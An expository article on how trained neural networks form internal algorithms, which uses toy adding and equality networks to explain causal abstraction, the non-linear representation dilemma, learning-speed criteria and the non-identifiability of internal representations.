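# How trained neural networks form algorithms, and what a theory of their internal representations must explain

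## What a theory of algorithm formation has to explain

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Engineers choose the form of the function and collect examples of what it should do. An automatic procedure called training then adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit the examples. Networks made this way translate text, predict how proteins fold and write software, but nobody writes down the steps they follow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, puts it this way: "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

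Two fields work on the missing steps. Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained network computes its answers. Deep learning theory studies training itself, usually with mathematics and often in simplified networks. A theory of algorithm formation has to join the two by explaining which procedure a network ends up with, how the numbers inside the network encode the quantities the procedure works on, and why training led to that procedure when others would have fitted the examples equally well.

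### A network that adds two numbers

The smallest network that can add two numbers, a and b, has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and outputs w₁a + w₂b. A weight is a parameter that sets how much one quantity contributes to the next. When both weights are 1, the output is exactly a + b. But training starts from random values, say w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.2, so on the input (3, 4) the network outputs 2.3 instead of 7.

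The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A common choice is the squared error, which here is (2.3 − 7)² = 22.09. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss for each weight (how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly), then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

new weight = old weight − η × slope

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The two slopes are −28.2 and −37.6. With η = 0.01, the weights become 0.782 and 0.576, the output rises to 4.65 and the loss falls to about 5.5. Further training on this example alone would stop at weights of about 1.06 and 0.95, which give the right answer for 3 + 4 but a slightly wrong one for almost every other pair. Training needs examples with other numbers to bring both weights to 1.

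Larger networks stack such sums in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer form a vector. (Without the nonlinear function a stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum.)

We can add a layer of two units between the input and output of the adding network and give it only positive numbers. In one solution, the first unit passes on a, the second passes on b, and the output adds them. For the input (3, 4), the activations are (3, 4) and the output is 7. In another solution, the units compute 2a + b and a + 2b, and the output adds these and divides by three. The same input then gives activations of (10, 11), and the output is still 7. Both networks output a + b for every pair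 of positive numbers, so they have the same loss, and we can't yet tell which one training would produce.

Most of the research concerns two kinds of larger network. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time. At every step, it uses the same weights to update a vector of activations called its state. It could add two long numbers by reading the digits from right to left and holding the carry in its state.

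A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes all positions of a sequence in parallel. Components called attention heads move information between positions, and small layered networks transform the information at each position. Every component adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, which later components read.

### Algorithm, feature, representation, circuit

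Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, define an algorithm in the usual way, as a finite set of rules or operations for transforming inputs into outputs. For the study of networks, the important part is the steps between input and output, which produce intermediate variables. In column addition, these variables are the digit sums and the carry. A table of a hundred stored answers gives the same results for all pairs of one-digit numbers without computing a carry.

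A feature is a property of the input, or of an intermediate result, that the network's activations encode. In a network that adds numbers, the carry is a feature if some pattern in the activations tracks it. Researchers also use the word in other ways. Barez and colleagues use it for the pattern itself, a geometric structure in the space of activations, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit nodes among its meanings, each with different assumptions. To clarify the term, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, borrow philosophers' distinction between the vehicle, which is the internal state, and the content, which is what that state stands for. In the adding network, the activations that track the carry are the vehicle, and the carry is their content.

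A representation is the pattern of activations by which a network carries information about something, in a form that its later steps can use. The neuroscientist David Marr showed why the form matters in his 1982 book *Vision*, using the number thirty-seven, which is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. It is easy to see whether a number is a power of ten in Arabic numerals and whether it is a power of two in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some information explicit and other information harder to recover. So two networks may carry the same information and still differ in what their next layers can easily compute from it.

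A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that together produce a given behaviour. Finding a circuit shows where in the network the computation happens. But someone could find the circuit an adding network needs for carrying, confirm that the network fails without it, and still not know what procedure the circuit follows.

### Marr's three levels

The gap between a circuit and a procedure is one case of a more general distinction between levels of description. The standard account of these levels also comes from Marr, who illustrated them with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the device does and why. The register maps the pair (3, 4) to 7, and addition is the right operation because of what we expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles,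 and returning an item cancels its price. Those conditions are enough to define addition. The algorithmic level covers how the device adds, which includes a representation, such as Arabic numerals, and a procedure, such as starting with the last digits and carrying. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. These parts can differ even when the algorithm is the same, as when a child adds with a pencil and a register adds with transistors.

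Marr stressed that the levels constrain one another only loosely. Many algorithms can perform the same task, and each can run on many different devices. Knowing that a machine adds is therefore not enough to determine its algorithm. Even with a complete wiring diagram, someone still has to work out which algorithm the wiring implements.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. The top level is the best understood of the three because people specify the training objective, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). From this objective alone, McCoy and colleagues predicted in 2024 that a system trained on it should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that ought to be irrelevant. They tested this on several models of the time, including GPT-4. GPT-4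 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, a number that appears less often in writing. The training objective explains this pattern of errors well, but it doesn't explain what procedure GPT-4 uses to count.

The engineer who designs a cash register chooses all three levels. When people train a neural network, they choose the objective and the architecture, but gradient descent sets the weights and so determines the algorithm, which is the middle level, without anyone having chosen it.

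### What a network contains, and why training put it there

Knowing what mechanism a finished network contains may not help explain why training produced it. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most interpretability research stops at describing the mechanism. A typical study describes a circuit in a single model, often at a single moment of its training. Whether the same circuit exists in a larger model, or in one trained from different random starting weights, usually remains unknown. The paper calls for an account of training that explains why a behaviour emerged, so that developers can predict it early, intervene during training and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. Such an account would also apply to any network that the process produces, not just one set of weights.

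The most developed proposal for such an account comes from Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics" and compare it to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They note a rough match with Marr's levels, with physics corresponding to implementation and biology to the algorithm. The match is rougher than it looks, because all three of Marr's levels describe a device that already exists, whereas learning mechanics is mostly about how the device came about. One can ask why a mechanism formed at any of Marr's levels.

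Simon and colleagues think the theory should characterise the training process, internal representations, final weights and performance of networks. It should mostly describe coarse aggregate quantities, since tracking billions of individual parameters looks hopeless. The gas law does this for gases, relating pressure, volume and temperature without describing individual molecules. The theory should also make quantitative predictions that experiments could prove wrong.

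The adding network illustrates the kind of prediction they have in mind. Each step of gradient descent on the example 3 + 4 multiplies the error by 1 − 50η. At η = 0.01 the error halves at each step. Above η = 0.04 it grows at each step and training diverges. The 50 is the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes, and in general steps become unstable once the curvature exceeds 2/η. In a realistic network the curvature shifts as the weights move. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021, in three architectures and at several learning rates, that the largest curvature climbs during training and then hovers close to 2/η. According to Simon and colleagues, later work explains quantitatively why it stops there. Why it climbs is still unexplained for realistic networks.

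This law is precise and anyone can check it, but it doesn't describe which algorithm the network has learned. The same is true of the best-known regularity in the field, the scaling laws, by which a large model's loss falls predictably as its size, data and computing budget grow. Simon and colleagues concede that their learning mechanics is quantitative but too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself, while interpretability studies meaning but remains largely qualitative. They want interpretability to find mechanisms that need explaining, and learning mechanics to explain how those mechanisms form and to test the assumptions interpretability relies on, such as the assumption that features correspond to directions in the space of activations.

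Part of the difficulty, they suggest, is that meaningful functions are hard to write down. Nobody can state mathematically what separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, which is why people train networks to tell them apart. But the rules of arithmetic can be stated exactly, so one can compare them with what a network computes. This makes arithmetic a natural place for the two fields to meet.

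Simon and colleagues also argue that the problem is hard because networks are complex, even though nothing about the process is hidden. Researchers can inspect all four ingredients of a trained network: its architecture, data, objective and learning rule. They can also read every weight at every step, change one ingredient and run the training again, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. This is true in principle, but researchers don't have such access to every network. Ku and colleagues point out that the companies behind many of the leading systems keep the weights and training data private, so outsiders can study only behaviour. A theory built on open networks would have to carry over to closed ones. Whether any such theory is possible, or worth the effort, is disputed.

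### Five requirements

A theory of how algorithms form in trained networks should meet five requirements. It may do well on one and fail another.

1. It needs a criterion for when a network carries out an algorithm, and some networks must fail it. The stored table and the column-by-column adder agree on every pair of one-digit numbers, so matching outputs cannot be enough. Nor is it enough that damage to a component changes the behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate that finding from the stronger claim that the component performs a particular operation. The criterion also has to name the inputs it covers, because a mechanistic explanation always relates to a given behaviour and a given distribution of examples, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it.

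2. Networks that behave alike can differ inside, and the theory has to state what stays the same across them. Anyone who averages results over different random starts has already decided, as Biderman and colleagues observe, that the details of each run are noise. That may be correct, but it needs an argument. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) offers one for networks that add as on a clock face: they look different as circuits and share a single procedure at a more abstract level. Choosing the level is most of the difficulty. Describe networks too finely and no two match; describe them too coarsely and everything that adds counts as the same.

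3. For each variable of the algorithm, the theory has to state where in the activations it sits and in what form. Single units are a poor guess. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that neurons, attention heads and whole layers all fail as natural parts. The account must also separate information that is present from information that the network uses. In the mixed adding network, with activations h₁ = 2a + b and h₂ = a + 2b, anyone can recover a exactly as (2h₁ − h₂)/3. The network never does this. Its output depends only on h₁ + h₂.

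4. From the architecture, data, objective and learning rule, it should be possible to derive which solution training reaches, and when. For two weights and one example this takes a line of algebra: gradient descent with a small enough learning rate ends at the correct pair of weights nearest to its starting point. For deep networks many researchers suspect a preference for simple solutions, but Simon and colleagues list the right measure of simplicity as an open question, and the choice matters even in the toy case. The tidy adding network uses four connections and the mixed one six. Yet if one rescales the layers so that the outputs stay the same, the sum of the squared weights can fall to about 3.0 in the mixed network and no lower than 4 in the tidy one. Count connections and the tidy network is simpler; add up squared weights and the mixed one is.

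5. The theory has to make predictions that a measurement could refute, and some of them must concern the inside of the network. Sharkey and colleagues go as far as to define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Prediction alone is too weak a test, because a curve fitted to past training runs can forecast the next one and explain nothing, as Biderman and colleagues warn. The prediction should follow from the proposed mechanism. If a network really adds column by column, then switching on the activations that encode the carry should raise the next digit by one (or turn a 9 into a 0), whatever the numbers. If the digit does something else, the account is wrong.

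## When a network counts as carrying out an algorithm

Causal abstraction turns the kind of test just proposed for the carry into a definition. By this definition, a network carries out an algorithm if its activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing the activations has the same effect as changing the corresponding variables.

The usual example is a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) is also the relation within the second. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but there is no evidence that pigeons can. With numbers in place of objects, the task is to compute (a==b)==(c==d), where == gives True if its two sides are equal and False otherwise.

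### Swapping a variable between two inputs

We start the test by writing the algorithm as a graph of variables. Here the four inputs feed two intermediate variables, a==b and c==d, which feed the output. Because each variable depends only on the ones before it, we can replace any variable's value and recompute those after it.

In this example, the base input is 1, 1, 0, 5. Its first pair matches, its second doesn't, and the output is False. The source input is 4, 0, 2, 2. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the base input but gives one variable the value it has when the algorithm runs on the source input.

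| Run | a==b | c==d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1, 0, 5 | True | False | False |
| Source: 4, 0, 2, 2 | False | True | False |
| Base, with a==b from the source | False | False | True |

The output becomes True, although both inputs give False on their own. So a network that outputs True after the corresponding swap can't have copied the source's answer.

To make the corresponding swap in a network, we need an alignment map, a function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. The map is obvious for some networks, such as this one adapted from an example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). Its first layer has four units, which compute a − b, b − a, c − d and d − c and replace negative results with zero. The first two units are both zero exactly when a equals b, so we assign them to a==b, and we assign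 the other two to c==d. Later layers add each pair of units to get the distances p = |a − b| and q = |c − d|. The network then outputs |p − q| − 0.99(p + q), or zero if that is negative, and an output of zero means True. This always gives the right answer for single digits.

On the base, the four activations are (0, 0, 0, 5) and the output is 0.05, which means False. On the source, the activations are (4, 0, 0, 0). Replacing the base's first two activations with the source's gives (4, 0, 0, 5). The formula then gives 1 − 8.91 and the output is zero, which means True, as the algorithm predicts.

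Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and for each intermediate variable, then count how often the network's output matches the algorithm's. The resulting share is the interchange intervention accuracy. This network scores 100%. The strict definition behind the score is an equation:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Suppose we make an intervention i on the network L and the matching intervention ω(i) on the algorithm H. Running the altered network and translating the result with τ must give the same state as running the altered algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition alone doesn't determine where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is located. A constructive abstraction also requires each variable to have its own separate group of activations.

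Trained networks are rarely as tidy as the hand-built one. Geiger and colleagues had earlier trained a network on the equality task and found no groups of neurons that matched the two comparisons. They found a match only after rotating the space of activations, so that each variable corresponded to a few directions instead of a few neurons. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes each trial as follows: the method rotates the activations for the base and source inputs, swaps the chosen coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's.

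Researchers have to write the algorithm first, because it supplies the right answers for the swaps. Muratore and Mathis (2026) relax this requirement in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. Researchers declare only how a swap should change the answer, and the method takes the expected answers from the network itself. On a standard benchmark, it performs about as well as alignment with prepared labels.

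With a fixed map, the test can give a clear negative result. In indirect object identification, a language model has to continue a text such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" with the name Anna. Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, does this with an algorithm in which some attention heads suppress the repeated name and others then copy the remaining name to the output. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested this proposal with heads chosen in advance. Swaps at the copying heads gave the predicted answer 99.5% of the time, but swaps at the suppressing heads gave it only 64.5% of the time. Either the algorithm is wrong about the intermediate step, or that step also involves other parts of the network.

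### What an unrestricted map can do

The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible translation, however complicated. A rotation seems harmless, but allowing every reversible translation causes problems even in a network with two units.

Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit in which one unit, u, holds a==b. A second unit, v, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies v. Nothing else in the circuit uses u, and no unit holds c==d. Most people would deny that this circuit compares the pairs separately and then combines the results. But suppose we translate u as a==b and "u equals v" as c==d. This translation is reversible, since u and "u equals v" together determine v. On the base input, u is True and v is False, so the translation correctly gives True for a==b and False for c==d. We then replace the value of a==b with its value on the source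 input, False, which makes both translated variables False. When we translate back, u is False and differs from v, so v must be True. The circuit outputs True, which matches the algorithm's output.

The translation works for every pair of inputs, but only because translating back overwrites v, which holds the answer. No rotation of u and v could do this, because whether two units agree is not a weighted sum of their values.

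Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the trick is general. If one allows any reversible map in each layer, then every algorithm that gives the right answers on a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. Their theorem restricts swaps to values that arise from actual inputs, as researchers do in practice, and it has five conditions:

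- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has, for each possible answer, some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm a unit of its own, in the right order, with a unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

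Most of these conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random real-valued weights almost surely represents different inputs differently. The condition on reachable answers can fail because some language models have tokens they can never output, but Sutter and colleagues judge this to be rare.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. There are only countably many inputs and uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give each input a code number and write a version of that code into every coordinate. The coordinate for a==b then encodes the whole input, which is enough to determine whether a equals b. After our swap, this coordinate contains the code for 4, 0, 2, 2, while the others still contain the code for 1, 1, 0, 5. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so we can choose where the reverse map sends it. The mixture is enough to work out that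 the algorithm would output True, so we define the reverse map to send it to an activation vector from which the network outputs True. There are uncountably many such vectors and only countably many mixtures, so an unused vector is always available.

In this construction, the comparison is made entirely in the definition of the map. The network provides a distinct activation vector for each input and a way of producing each answer, but it never has to compute a==b as a separate step.

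The theorem would still hold if we required swapped activations to look normal, because the reverse map can send each mixture to a point as close as we like to the activations of an ordinary input with the right answer. The requirement is still useful because common interventions often push activations outside the range a network normally produces, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows. There, they can set off pathways that are otherwise inactive and still give the expected output. Checking interventions in real networks is also hard because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes, we don't know which ones succeed for the right reason.

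### Perfect scores from untrained networks

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps, using reversible neural networks of various sizes in place of the rotation.

On the equality task, they reproduced the earlier results with linear maps, where the match with the algorithm drops sharply in the third layer. With non-linear maps, the match was close to perfect in every layer. The best maps scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights. The one failure was an algorithm that stores the first object and does everything else in a single step. It stayed near 50% with every map they tried, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists.

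The most informative experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. If P, Q and R are three comparisons, then "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" always has the same value as "Q and (P or R)", but the intermediate variables differ. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to hold the first formula's intermediate variables in their second layer, and others to hold the second's. With linear maps, the correct formula scored near 100% each time, and the other scored about 75% or 65%. With non-linear maps, both formulas scored nearly perfectly, so the test could no longer distinguish which formula's variables a network had been trained to hold.

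They then tested indirect object identification in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, on versions with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models don't learn the task even after full training, but maps still aligned them with an algorithm for solving it, though less accurately than before training. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so these results extend the problem for causal abstraction beyond what the proof covers.

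Simpler maps scored better as the model trained. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps came close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task. Something in the network therefore becomes easier to translate into the algorithm during training, but a powerful map's score doesn't show this change.

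### Putnam's argument about physical systems

Philosophers met a version of this problem decades earlier. On a simple view of physical computation, a system runs a program if we can map its physical states onto the program's states so that they follow one another in the right order. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that this view makes computation trivial. A rock passes through a series of distinct physical states. We can label the first with the first state of any program, the next with the second, and so on, and by this standard the rock runs the program. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992.

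David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the mapping has to meet stricter conditions. It must cover what the system would have done from other states or with other inputs, so labeling the states in one actual history isn't enough. Computational states also have parts, such as the digits in a calculation. Each part needs its own counterpart in the system, and the counterparts have to affect one another as the program specifies.

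Causal abstraction includes both of Chalmers's conditions. Interventions test what would have happened otherwise, and each variable has its own coordinates. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe Sutter and colleagues' theorem as an even stronger triviality argument. The theorem avoids Chalmers's reply because an unrestricted map can define coordinates that aren't parts of the network in any ordinary sense.

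Putnam's argument assumes almost nothing about the rock, but the theorem requires a network that gives every input different activations. If two inputs produce identical activations, no map can recover which input produced them.

Geiger and colleagues accept the conclusion. They argue that if the aim is only to control one network on a fixed set of inputs, a causal explanation needs nothing more than a map that guarantees perfect control, however contrived it looks. So they keep the permissive definition but hold that some true claims of this kind explain little. People usually want to predict how a network will behave on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with either. Williams and colleagues similarly hold that the best way to divide a network into parts depends on the purpose, and that there may be no single true division.

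This position is coherent, but a useful criterion has to exclude some networks, and the permissive definition excludes hardly any that solve the task. The exclusions therefore have to come from limits on the map or from some other kind of evidence.

### Restricting the map

The simplest limit is to allow only linear maps. In the experiment with the two formulas, linear maps gave the right answer where more powerful maps failed. But this limit assumes that networks encode information linearly, and how they encode it is part of what researchers want to discover. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that the networks stored a symbol's position in the size of the activation vector and its identity in the direction. A linear map would miss a variable stored in the vector's size. Linear maps can also mislead, since Sutter and colleagues found that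 they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, a sign that the map may have learned some of the task itself.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) goes further and fixes the map before measuring anything, keeping a subset of the network's activations as they are instead of learning a translation. This closes the loophole, but the method can find only algorithms whose variables line up with those activations. Other researchers allow more flexible maps. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) learns a reversible non-linear map through interchange interventions. The organisers of a 2025 competition on locating variables in language models, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), also accepted non-linear maps and ranked entries by interchange intervention accuracy. Because such maps can score highly even on untrained networks, a high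 score is weak evidence that a network uses an algorithm unless the same method scores badly on a network known not to use it.

Another option is to allow complicated maps but penalize their complexity, so that a simple map with a good score counts for more than a complicated one with a perfect score. The Pythia results make this attractive, because the map needed there became simpler as the model learned. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies an extra layer. Sutter and colleagues recall that researchers never settled the same argument about probes, the small models that predict a property from activations. They also report that in some networks trained on the three comparisons, the linear score for one formula rose early in training and later fell, while the non-linear score stayed near perfect. They suggest that the network may have kept the algorithm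 and changed to a more complicated encoding. If so, a complexity penalty would make it look as if the network had stopped using the algorithm.

A better test is whether the map works on inputs unlike those used to find it. The theorem shows that a map exists for a known set of inputs, but it doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from a sample. In the main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but contained names that had also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, no map they tried worked on the untrained model. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one did reasonably well.

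That is the clearest separation between trained and untrained networks in their results. But testing on new inputs doesn't always produce such a separation. In the tasks with random vectors, almost every test input was new, and the non-linear maps still scored over 80% on untrained networks and nearly 100% for the wrong formula. The test inputs apparently have to be new in kind, and someone has to decide what counts as a new kind. This is easy with names, since an algorithm for finding the recipient shouldn't depend on who the people are.

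The best argument for this test is that it has a practical use. In 2025, Huang and colleagues used only linear maps and found that locating an algorithm's variables inside a language model helps predict whether the model will be right on altered versions of a task. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might be altered by changing the currency from dollars to lira. Geiger and colleagues interpret this as a case where the variables are part of how the network itself works, so it can fit new inputs into the same procedure.

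For now, the strength of a claim that a network carries out an algorithm depends on the restrictions placed on the map between the two. An accuracy of 100% means little by itself. Researchers should therefore fix the restrictions before looking at the results, and report what the same procedure gives for an untrained network, for a rival algorithm and for new kinds of input.

### Identifying an algorithm by what the network learns next

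All these proposals look for parts of the network that correspond to steps of the algorithm. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, suggests instead defining a network's algorithm by how quickly it learns altered tasks.

A network trained to output 2x + 2 might double the input and then add 2, or add 1 and then double the sum, computing 2(x + 1). Both algorithms give the same output for every x. Retraining the network to output 4x + 4 requires one change in 2(x + 1), which becomes 4(x + 1), but two changes in 2x + 2. Retraining it to output 4x + 2 instead requires one change in 2x + 2, but two in 2(x + 1), which becomes 4(x + ½). Whichever new task the network learns faster should therefore indicate which algorithm it was using.

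Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, tried this on 100 small networks. They trained each network on six pairs of new tasks, from 4x + 2 against 4x + 4 up to 20x + 2 against 20x + 20, and assigned it an algorithm if it learned the predicted task faster in at least five pairs. By this test, 13 networks used 2x + 2, 54 used 2(x + 1), and 33 were left unassigned. Coin flips would have assigned an algorithm to only about 22. The two groups didn't differ noticeably in accuracy or in the similarity of their activations, and their weights differed only slightly. The intermediate values didn't distinguish them either, because both 2x and x + 1 could be read perfectly from every layer of every network.

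The comparison with coin flips overstates the evidence, because the six pairs are similar and a network that prefers 4x + 4 will probably also prefer 8x + 8. Still, the experiment shows that networks with the same outputs can differ consistently in what they learn easily. It is less clear whether this is a difference in algorithm.

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues doesn't apply to this criterion, because there is no map to make more powerful. But the criterion does require a similar choice. To predict which task is easier, we have to count changes, and the count depends on which changes we allow. Going from 2x + 2 to 4x + 4 takes two changes if we edit the numbers one by one, but only one if "double the result" is allowed. The criterion will need a general measure of the distance between algorithms, which Morrison and colleagues say they are developing.

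The learning-speed criterion also has an odd consequence, which Morrison and colleagues illustrate with a tiny network built by hand to double its input and then add 2. Under ordinary gradient descent, this network learns 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4. Under a learning rule that also pulls the weights towards one another, it learns 4x + 4 faster. The criterion therefore implies that the same weights carry out 2x + 2 under one rule and 2(x + 1) under the other. Morrison and colleagues leave open whether the criterion is wrong here or a network's algorithm depends on its learning rule.

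The second option seems hard to accept if the goal is to explain how a finished network gets from input to output, because each step of that computation is the same whatever rule someone might later use to train the network. Learning speed looks more like evidence about what training will do next, which a theory of algorithm formation also needs. The method can't be used on a network that no longer learns, and Morrison and colleagues expect that it may need too much data to be practical for the largest language models.

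Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an algorithm without specifying what that algorithm is. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether the other network's activations resemble the original's about as closely as the variants' do, allowing for linear transformations. The result is a score from 0 to 1.

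They calibrated the score on 600 transformers built to follow six known procedures for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four procedures sort the numbers and two count them. The sorting networks scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another and 0.01 when compared with the counting networks. On indirect object identification, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The method can show that two networks work differently before anyone knows how either works, but it relies on linear similarity, so its results still depend on how the networks encode information.

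## Many internal solutions for one behaviour

Two networks can both add a and b correctly on every input but do the addition in different layers. One, the late adder, has two hidden units that hold a and b, and its readout (the last layer of weights) sums them. The other, the early adder, has hidden units that hold a + b and b, and its readout copies the first and ignores the second. On the input (3, 4), the late adder's hidden activations are (3, 4) and the early adder's are (7, 4), but both networks output 7.

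Neither network uses a nonlinear function, so each amounts to two tables of weights, or matrices. W₁ turns the input into the hidden activations, and W₂ turns those into the output. For any matrix G that has an inverse,

W₂W₁ = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)

The new first layer applies G to the old activations, and the new readout undoes it. In the late adder, W₁ leaves the input unchanged and W₂ is (1, 1). If G turns (a, b) into (a + b, b), then W₂G⁻¹ is (1, 0), which gives the early adder. Each invertible G gives a different network that adds.

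A nonlinear function between the layers rules out most choices of G, but two kinds still work in any network that replaces negative values with zero. We can reorder the hidden units, as long as their outgoing weights move with them. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings. We can also multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

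Reordering and rescaling only change labels and units, so any account of a network's algorithm should ignore them. The two adders are a harder case because they add in different places, yet a linear map converts the activations of one exactly into those of the other. This is a simple example of non-identifiability, where the available evidence fits several explanations equally well.

### What fixes a representation

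Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived all the optimal solutions of a linear network with one hidden layer, for any training data. They compared these solutions using a table of similarities between inputs, where each entry is the dot product of two inputs' hidden activation vectors. The entry for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0 in the late adder and 1 in the early adder, although both networks output 1 for both inputs.

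Networks that behave the same way can have very different internal activations. In one solution, the activations for a set of items form the outline of an elephant when plotted, and the network makes no more errors than before. Braun and colleagues also took a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits and reshaped its activations on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer on any training image.

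Trained networks don't usually have elephant-shaped internal representations, so something other than the outputs must constrain those representations. In the linear case, neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs can explain the constraint, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁, which G doesn't change.

With noise in the weights, by contrast, an error in a readout weight is multiplied by the activation it reads, and an error in a first-layer weight is multiplied by the readout weight that follows. A network that tolerates these errors best therefore keeps its activations and readout weights small, so it doesn't represent information the task doesn't need. Braun and colleagues proved that such a network's table of similarities is unique and depends only on the training data.

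Minimising the sum of squared weights also makes the table unique. For our adders, the lowest possible sum is about 2.83. One way to reach it is with a single unit that computes 0.84(a + b) and has a readout weight of 1.19. This network gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) identical activations, so we can't recover a or b from them.

The analysis doesn't show which of the possible solutions gradient descent reaches, but it does affect how we should interpret comparisons between networks. Researchers often measure how well one network's activations predict another's and treat a high score as a sign that the two work alike. In these linear networks, the score depended more on the type of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function. If a network's activations carry a lot of irrelevant information, they can predict the activations of almost any other network well.

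### Rival circuits inside one network

Even a single network with known weights can have several explanations. One example is a network that computes whether exactly one of a and b is 1. It has four hidden units, which replace negative results with zero. If their outputs are p, q, r and s, the network outputs (p − 2q + r + s)/2, and any output above ¼ counts as True.

| Input | p = a + b | q = a + b − 1 | r = a − b | s = b − a | Output |
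|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we delete r and s, the output for the True cases drops to ½, but every answer is still right. The same happens if we delete p and q instead. So the network contains two circuits that share no units, and since each is enough for the task, neither is necessary.

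The circuit made of p and q also has two interpretations. We can say that p detects "a or b", q detects "a and b", and the output is True when the first holds and the second doesn't. Or we can say that p counts the ones and q subtracts two when a and b are both one, which leaves the last digit of their binary sum. Both interpretations correctly predict the output when we swap the value of p or q between any two inputs.

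In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on tasks of this kind and enumerated the explanations that meet the field's standards. They used both of the usual strategies. In the first, they found a circuit and then interpreted it. In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for its variables in the network, scoring the match by interchange intervention accuracy. Neither strategy led to a unique explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and single circuits had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match it in more than one place.

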